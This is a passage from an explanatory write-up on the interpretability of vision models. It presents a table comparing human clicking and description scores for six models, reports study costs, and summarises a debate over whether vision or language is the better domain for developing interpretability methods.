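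| Model | What it learned from | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the classifier of the same size, on both tests. They were better at classifying images, but Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between classification ability and interpretability. The study covered only six models, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Interpretability was much more closely linked to how much each feature concentrated on a small part of the image. People find it harder to say what a feature means when it responds to much of the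 scene.

A model with many features that people can recognize but not describe should score well on clicking and badly on descriptions. Across the six models, the two scores mostly rose and fell together. Individual features of this kind can still exist, but they don't seem to explain the differences between these models.

Ordinary classifiers have features that people find relatively easy to understand, which makes them convenient testbeds for practising a method. But a method that produces clear features on a classifier may not work as well on a newer vision model, let alone a language model. Quick impressions can also mislead, as people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last on both tests.

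Human judgements of images are cheap to collect. Colin and colleagues paid about 440 people $2.95 each, roughly $1,300 in total, for more than 15,000 responses. A comparable study of text would probably take longer, but researchers increasingly use language models to judge text features, as Korznikov and colleagues did with the Sparse Transformer. Human checks remain valuable because language models can make mistakes, but people don't need to read every passage.

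### The multimodal argument

Joseph's main argument for studying vision was that the most capable AI systems already process images as well as text. She thought safety research would have to cover both, and called it "crucial" to build up interpretability beyond language. This is a reason to study vision for its own sake, but it doesn't make an image classifier a good place to develop methods for language models.

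Another commenter objected that interpretability had not yet done anything clearly useful in any domain. They compared Joseph's position to arguing that researchers can't study only how to build fusion power plants in the United States because many countries will eventually need them, when the main obstacle is getting one to work at all. The commenter still thought it reasonable to study a variety of models, partly to check that images pose no additional problems, but saw no reason to expect that a method that solved the problem for language would fail on vision.

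Joseph mostly agreed, but in reply to the earlier comment about nameless features, she suggested that vision might be the more general case and language the special one. Language already divides the world into concepts that suit people, so a method that works on text may depend on these ready-made concepts, which other data lack. She compared this to the relationship between ordinary algebra and abstract algebra, which studies a much wider range of structures. Future AI systems might also take in data that people have no words for, much as bees see ultraviolet light. She described these ideas as intuitions she had not yet formalized.

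Feature visualization was developed on images and did not carry over easily to language, which counts against the idea that vision is the more general case. Sparse autoencoders moved from language to images, although Joseph and colleagues needed far more active features per image patch than is usual per token. That difference gives some support to her idea that vision is more general, since it revealed an assumption about sparsity that had seemed safe in language. It suggests using vision to check methods that already work on text, rather than to develop them cheaply in the first place.

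The argument from multimodal systems also supports studying models other than classifiers. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) joined a vision transformer to a language model and trained only a linear connection between them, leaving both models unchanged. They could then study how information from an image enters the language model, which is impossible with a classifier. Rudman reports that the vision components of several multimodal models represent quite different shapes in almost the same way, and that the models do very badly at counting the sides of abstract shapes. Researchers who want to explain that failure have to study vision.
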